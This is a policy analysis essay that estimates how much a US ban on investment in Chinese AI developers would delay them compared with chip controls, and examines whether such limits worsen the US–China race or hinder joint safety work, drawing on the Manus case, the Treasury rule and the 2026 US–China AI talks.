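Suppose American investors pay for 20 percent of a Chinese developer's computing power, and a ban removes all of that money. Other investors replace half. The developer now has 90 percent of the compute it would have had. If its compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it needs to get back to where it would have been is:

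delay in years = ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(*g*)

If compute grows fourfold a year, the delay is about 28 days (0.076 years). If chip controls instead halved the developer's compute, the delay would be ln(2) ÷ ln(4) years, or exactly six months.

Fourfold growth is probably too fast for China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that the training compute of top Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with about fivefold elsewhere. Slower growth makes each loss take longer to recover from:

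| Growth in compute per year | American money lost, half replaced | American money lost, none replaced | Compute halved by chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (Chinese models) | 35 days | 74 days | 7.6 months |
| Fourfold | 28 days | 59 days | 6 months |
| Fivefold (models elsewhere) | 24 days | 51 days | 5.2 months |

At the Chinese growth rate, and with a fairly generous guess about the American share, the ban delays the developer by about five weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei wants.

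The model leaves out factors that could lengthen or shorten the delay. It ignores investors' expertise and contacts, so it could understate the effect on a young company. It also assumes that less money means proportionally less compute. If Liang was right and chips are the bottleneck, a developer that loses some funding may still buy every chip it can get and cut other spending, leaving a delay close to zero. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay, from 35 days to about 18 if they continue to halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. Copying from American models or stealing them could shorten it further.

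A developer with 10 percent less compute every year stays about five weeks behind where it would have been. The delay grows only if the lost money would also have paid for faster growth.

### Chip controls as a comparison

The gap between the investment and chip columns reflects more than convenient assumptions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how different policies would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under robust enforcement, in which the United States polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the ratio in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

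If the American total stayed the same, that would mean halving the compute available to Chinese firms, a delay of seven or eight months under the simple model above. This estimate is rough because Rhodium Group counts all computing power, not just what developers use for training. By 2030 the ratio could be between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending mostly on how many chips China makes for itself. Under a more transactional policy that lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030.

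These scenarios model chips and remote access, not investment. If an investment ban reduced every Chinese developer's compute by 10 percent, a ratio of 6 to 1 would become 6.7 to 1. Few Chinese developers are likely to depend on American investors enough to lose that much.

### Would a larger lead make it safe to slow down?

Some writers think the United States could already slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times China's AI compute, and considers this multiyear advantage more important than a research lead of a few months. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American labs could therefore use twice as much compute for research as China does, still extend their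 lead, and devote the rest to safety and security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise starts from a tenfold compute advantage and puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

If they are right, investment limits are mostly unnecessary for this purpose. Cutting Chinese compute by a tenth would turn Parrack's 9 to 1 ratio into 10 to 1, and it is hard to think of a safety measure that would be reckless at 9 to 1 but acceptable at 10 to 1.

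A national total can be misleading, however. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that despite its overall deficit, China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors, because it can concentrate them. That would become harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions. Parrack also warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or copy research secrets overnight. In that case, better security at American laboratories would protect far more of the lead than an investment ban could add.

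Slowing down by exactly as much as the lead allows also requires knowing how big the lead is. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since a country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robotics or manufacturing. Investors are one source of information about the lead. Emily Benson of CSIS pointed out in the interview with Schneider and Hauser that the more the United States decouples from Chinese technology, the less it can see of that technology. A ban could therefore add a few weeks to the lead while making its size less certain, and cautious American officials might respond by allowing less of a slowdown.

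### Who would make developers use the time?

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time matters even if AI systems take over most of the alignment research. But nobody has to use a lead over China to work on safety. Anthropic's most immediate competitor is OpenAI, and delaying China's AI development does not ease the competition between them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself while its companies compete for customers and investment.

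Recent events give some support to that doubt. OpenAI paused work and canceled a release in 2026, but Parrack describes these as consequences of safety failures. The company stopped because something had gone wrong, not because it had decided that its lead over China gave it time to slow down.

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal solution to the problem. As Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Developers whose models reached a given level of capability would need matching safeguards before going further. Amodei prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would check whether companies kept their promises.

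Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next ones. If each wait delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, two of them would use up 28 days of the 35-day delay in the example above. OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but Parekh notes that it specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

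Rules like Amodei's would make developers much more likely to use a lead for safety work, though they might not use enough of it. Mowshowitz supports the chip bills and thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

The outbound program places no such duties on American AI developers. It might even speed them up a little, because a fund that cannot invest in a Beijing laboratory could put some of that money into one in San Francisco.

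## Do investment limits intensify the US–China race and hinder safety cooperation?

A restriction that delays Chinese developers by a few weeks could still make AI more dangerous if the Chinese government responded by racing harder or refusing to cooperate on safety. Critics of American technology policy, most of whom are writing about chips rather than investment, describe several ways this might happen. Restrictions could signal hostile intent, push China to become self-reliant, provoke retaliation, or cut the business ties through which each country learns what the other is doing.

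### Hostile signals

The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the broadest case, arguing that American policy has blocked progress toward an international safety regime because no guardrails can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It also warns that if both governments believe the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, either might consider attacking the other's data centers when it fears falling behind. In the essay's account, China might also move against Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced AI chips.

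The essay criticizes chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule. Its Taiwan scenario does not apply to investment limits, because a ban on buying shares in Beijing start-ups gives China no new reason to want Taiwanese factories. Its point about hostile signals might apply, particularly under the 2026 proposal. American officials could describe the 2025 rule as a limit on military technology, surveillance and the largest models, but they will find it harder to persuade Chinese officials that a ban on funding homework software has the same narrow purpose.

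A Chinese official and a state-run newspaper criticized Amodei's September essay calling for restrictions, though again the subject was chips. Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

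Stan also presents the Chinese commerce ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" as an answer to Amodei, but this is probably a mistake. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry made the charge on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, in response to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

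In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology policy observer Xiang Ligang accuses Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. Xiang points out that Amodei admits a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet wants to widen the American lead by limiting China's access to chips, computing power and models. Stan attributes this argument to three Chinese researchers, but the other two focus on commercial motives. Liu Shaoshan argues that describing AI as decisive for national security raises an AI company's valuation, and Xiao Qian argues that Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source competitors.

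Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar difficulty in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper offers a partial answer. According to a summary on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, it says that a lead of 12 to 24 months could create opportunities to work with China. Restricting first and bargaining later is a consistent strategy, but it fits less well with Chhabra's Senate testimony on Anthropic's behalf that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence. If he is right, dropping the restrictions would gain little cooperation, but any agreement won through a US lead would need very strict verification. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026),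 published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes Anthropic's paper for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue.

Hostile language may hinder cooperation independently of investment limits. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The study did not cover political leaders, who would decide whether to cooperate.

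The race also has causes that no change in investment policy would remove. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match Liu's specialist skills within a year. Liu keeps working because other companies would develop their models anyway, and because Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI widely. An American investment ban would add little to either motive.

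### Self-reliance and lost contacts

Ghulam Ali argued in China-US Focus in June 2025 that American restrictions have accelerated China's pursuit of technological self-reliance. *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives the example of Huawei, which is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips from Nvidia becomes Huawei's customer, and its payments help Huawei design a better chip.

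China does not have to invent anything to replace an American venture fund, because a start-up can hire the same engineers with a Chinese investor's money. The main effect of the limits may be on who influences the company. A start-up that replaces a California fund with a city government will have to pay more attention to officials, which could make its safety practices better or worse, depending on what the officials want.

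The worry about lost contacts applies more directly to investment. In a discussion of outbound investment, Emily Benson warned that the United States sees less of Chinese technology as it decouples. *A Costly Illusion of Control* raises a related concern that secrecy will make it harder for governments to judge how close the leading developers are to human-level AI.

An American with a board seat can learn about a Chinese company's plans, hiring and chip supply, but probably not much about whether its models are safe. Researchers can learn more about safety from the models themselves, and many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. But a Chinese draft of 16 October would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion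 parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed. If the restrictions applied to published weights, American safety researchers would lose far more than they could through the outbound program.

### Manus

In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *A Costly Illusion of Control* also counts China's limits on rare earths as retaliation for American controls, but the April 2025 limits came two days after new American tariffs and were more likely a response to those. In the September statement reported by Xinhua, China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation.

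One might expect China to retaliate against US investment limits by limiting American investment, and the Manus case can look like an example. Butterfly Effect, a company with Chinese founders, launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment a month later that valued the company at $500 million. The Treasury then opened an inquiry into whether the deal had broken the outbound rules. In May, Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had approved the deal because Manus built on other companies' models and did not train its own.

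In July 2025 Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. Meta announced in December that it was buying the company for about $2 billion, and Beijing soon began investigating. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to unwind it (Zhou, *The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of China's investment security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. In August Manus announced that it would resume independent operations (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

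American rules may have contributed to the dispute. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that reincorporating in Singapore let Manus's parent company bypass the US restrictions. But the staff moved after Benchmark had invested, and reincorporation alone would not have exempted the company from the 2025 rule if Chinese citizens still owned at least half of it. As a start-up with global ambitions, it also had commercial reasons to leave China.

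The Treasury objected to American money and expertise going into a Chinese company, while Beijing objected to Chinese technology leaving the country. Marina Zhang (2026) writes that Chinese officials classed some of Manus's capabilities as key technologies that needed approval before any transfer abroad. Beijing would have had that reason to block Meta even if the outbound program had never existed.

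Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify its review of Benchmark's investment in Manus, and thinks the broader control and location tests in the 2026 proposal are probably meant to prevent a repeat. A company that moves to Singapore as Manus did could therefore be off limits to American investors and still need Beijing's permission to sell itself.

### Beijing's limits on American capital

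Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese regulators had told several private technology companies to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The companies included Moonshot AI and StepFun, two leading developers of language models. Bloomberg also reported that regulators had decided ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

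The NDRC denied the story on 22 May. "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," spokesperson Li Chao said, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Li added that foreign investment must not harm China's national security or interests. But Bloomberg had described a requirement to get approval for foreign investment, and Li denied only a requirement to refuse it. Some approval process probably exists, but the government has not confirmed it.

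Bloomberg attributes the new limits to the Manus sale and mentions the American rules only as background. Other Chinese measures of 2026 also seem to have their own causes. According to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), new rules on Chinese investment abroad let the authorities review transfers of capital, technology and staff, and the analyst Christopher Beddor says they mainly target Chinese companies and investors. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links plans to limit model exports to concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The October draft cannot have been a response to the Treasury's proposal, which came six days later, although Chinese officials had known about the COINS Act for ten months.

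An American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot may now need Beijing's approval, and under the 2026 proposal the Treasury would forbid the investment anyway. Whatever caused this overlap, the more American capital Beijing turns away, the less the American ban achieves and the less it can harm commercial ties.

### Which joint safety work does the rule cover?

The claim that investment limits hinder safety cooperation can be checked against the rule. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024) list the kinds of deals the rule covers and say that other activities fall outside it unless they are meant to evade it. The rule treats four kinds of joint work as follows.

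| Joint work with a Chinese partner | Covered by the 2025 rule? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety paper | No | An investment attached to the work |
| Evaluating a model together | No | Payment in shares, or forming a joint venture to do it |
| Giving a grant to a safety team | No | A right to shares, profits or a board seat |
| Forming a joint venture | Yes, if the American partner knows it will do listed AI work | Keeping to work that is not on the list |

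The 2026 proposal would prohibit many more investments in AI developers, but a paper or a plain grant would still not count as an investment.

Joint ventures are the difficult case. The rule covers those formed with a Chinese person anywhere in the world, according to Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), so putting a joint safety institute in Singapore or Geneva would not exempt it. The rule would not cover an institute that only wrote standards, because it would not develop AI. An institute that built an AI tool to search for security flaws would probably need at least a notice, since penetration testing is a listed use. The 2025 rule's definition of "develop" also includes design research and testing prototypes, so an institute that tested unreleased models might count as a developer. If the final rule keeps that definition and adds the flat ban, an American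 laboratory could not legally help found such an institute without an exemption.

It is not always clear when a collaboration becomes a joint venture. Ropes & Gray's *Treasury Finalizes China-Focused Outbound Investment Security Program Rule* (2024) notes that the Treasury declined to define the term and relied on its plain English meaning. A license or sale would not ordinarily create one. Two laboratories have probably formed a joint venture if they put money and staff into a new organization, but almost certainly have not if they only share test results by email.

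This uncertainty could deter legal work. Covington's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) points out that the rule effectively regulates what companies do in China, and advises those working on AI there to adopt internal policies. A large company can pay lawyers to write those policies, but a small safety nonprofit might stop working with Chinese partners instead, especially after seeing the Treasury fine Amidi $200,000 over a missing form. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The Treasury could remove much of the doubt by exempting noncommercial safety research in the final rule, which would do very little harm to national security.

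Other restrictions are more likely to stop joint work outright. Export controls can apply to technical data that researchers share, whether or not anyone invests. Anthropic also bars access to its models from China and from companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, as Chhabra told the Senate. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to test Claude would run into that policy well before the outbound program became relevant.

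### Talks alongside controls

Rivals have negotiated over weapons before while restricting trade. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During that period, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses and in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet government rejected a trade agreement in January 1975 because of conditions Congress had attached, but the two sides kept negotiating and signed another arms treaty in 1979.

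That precedent is more reassuring about investment limits than about chip controls. An AI safety agreement might well limit computing power, which chip controls deny to China, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably complain that they were being asked to give up something they had already lost. The agreement would have little reason, however, to mention venture capital.

The United States might also be able to trade away its restrictions in a deal with China. *A Costly Illusion of Control* doubts this, and predicts "a rude awakening" for people who expect isolation to push China into accepting an American bargain. Investment limits look like a weak bargaining chip because China has plenty of capital and seems to be turning some American money away. Congress has put the program into law, so a president cannot simply cancel it as part of a deal. The Treasury could still offer to narrow the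 AI ban before it issues the final rule.

The 2026 talks show that controls and diplomacy can coexist. Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI by 9 September, according to Xinhua. After their summit later that month, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chan described progress on both in mid-October. The Treasury published its investment proposal six days later, and the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice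 of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no written statement from the talks that included this commitment.

None of this shows that the controls helped, or that they did no harm. The AI incidents of 2026 may have alarmed both governments enough to talk despite the controls, and the talks might have produced a written agreement if the controls had not existed. Chip controls may also have made China more willing to negotiate. This single sequence of events is consistent with all of these explanations. It is even weaker evidence about the 2026 proposal, which has not taken effect.

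The evidence that investment limits hinder safety cooperation would be stronger if a government had explicitly made its cooperation depend on lifting them. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. But at the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions and still took part. Chinese officials' statements in 2026 about Amodei, distillation and foreign investment did not make safety cooperation conditional on ending the outbound program.
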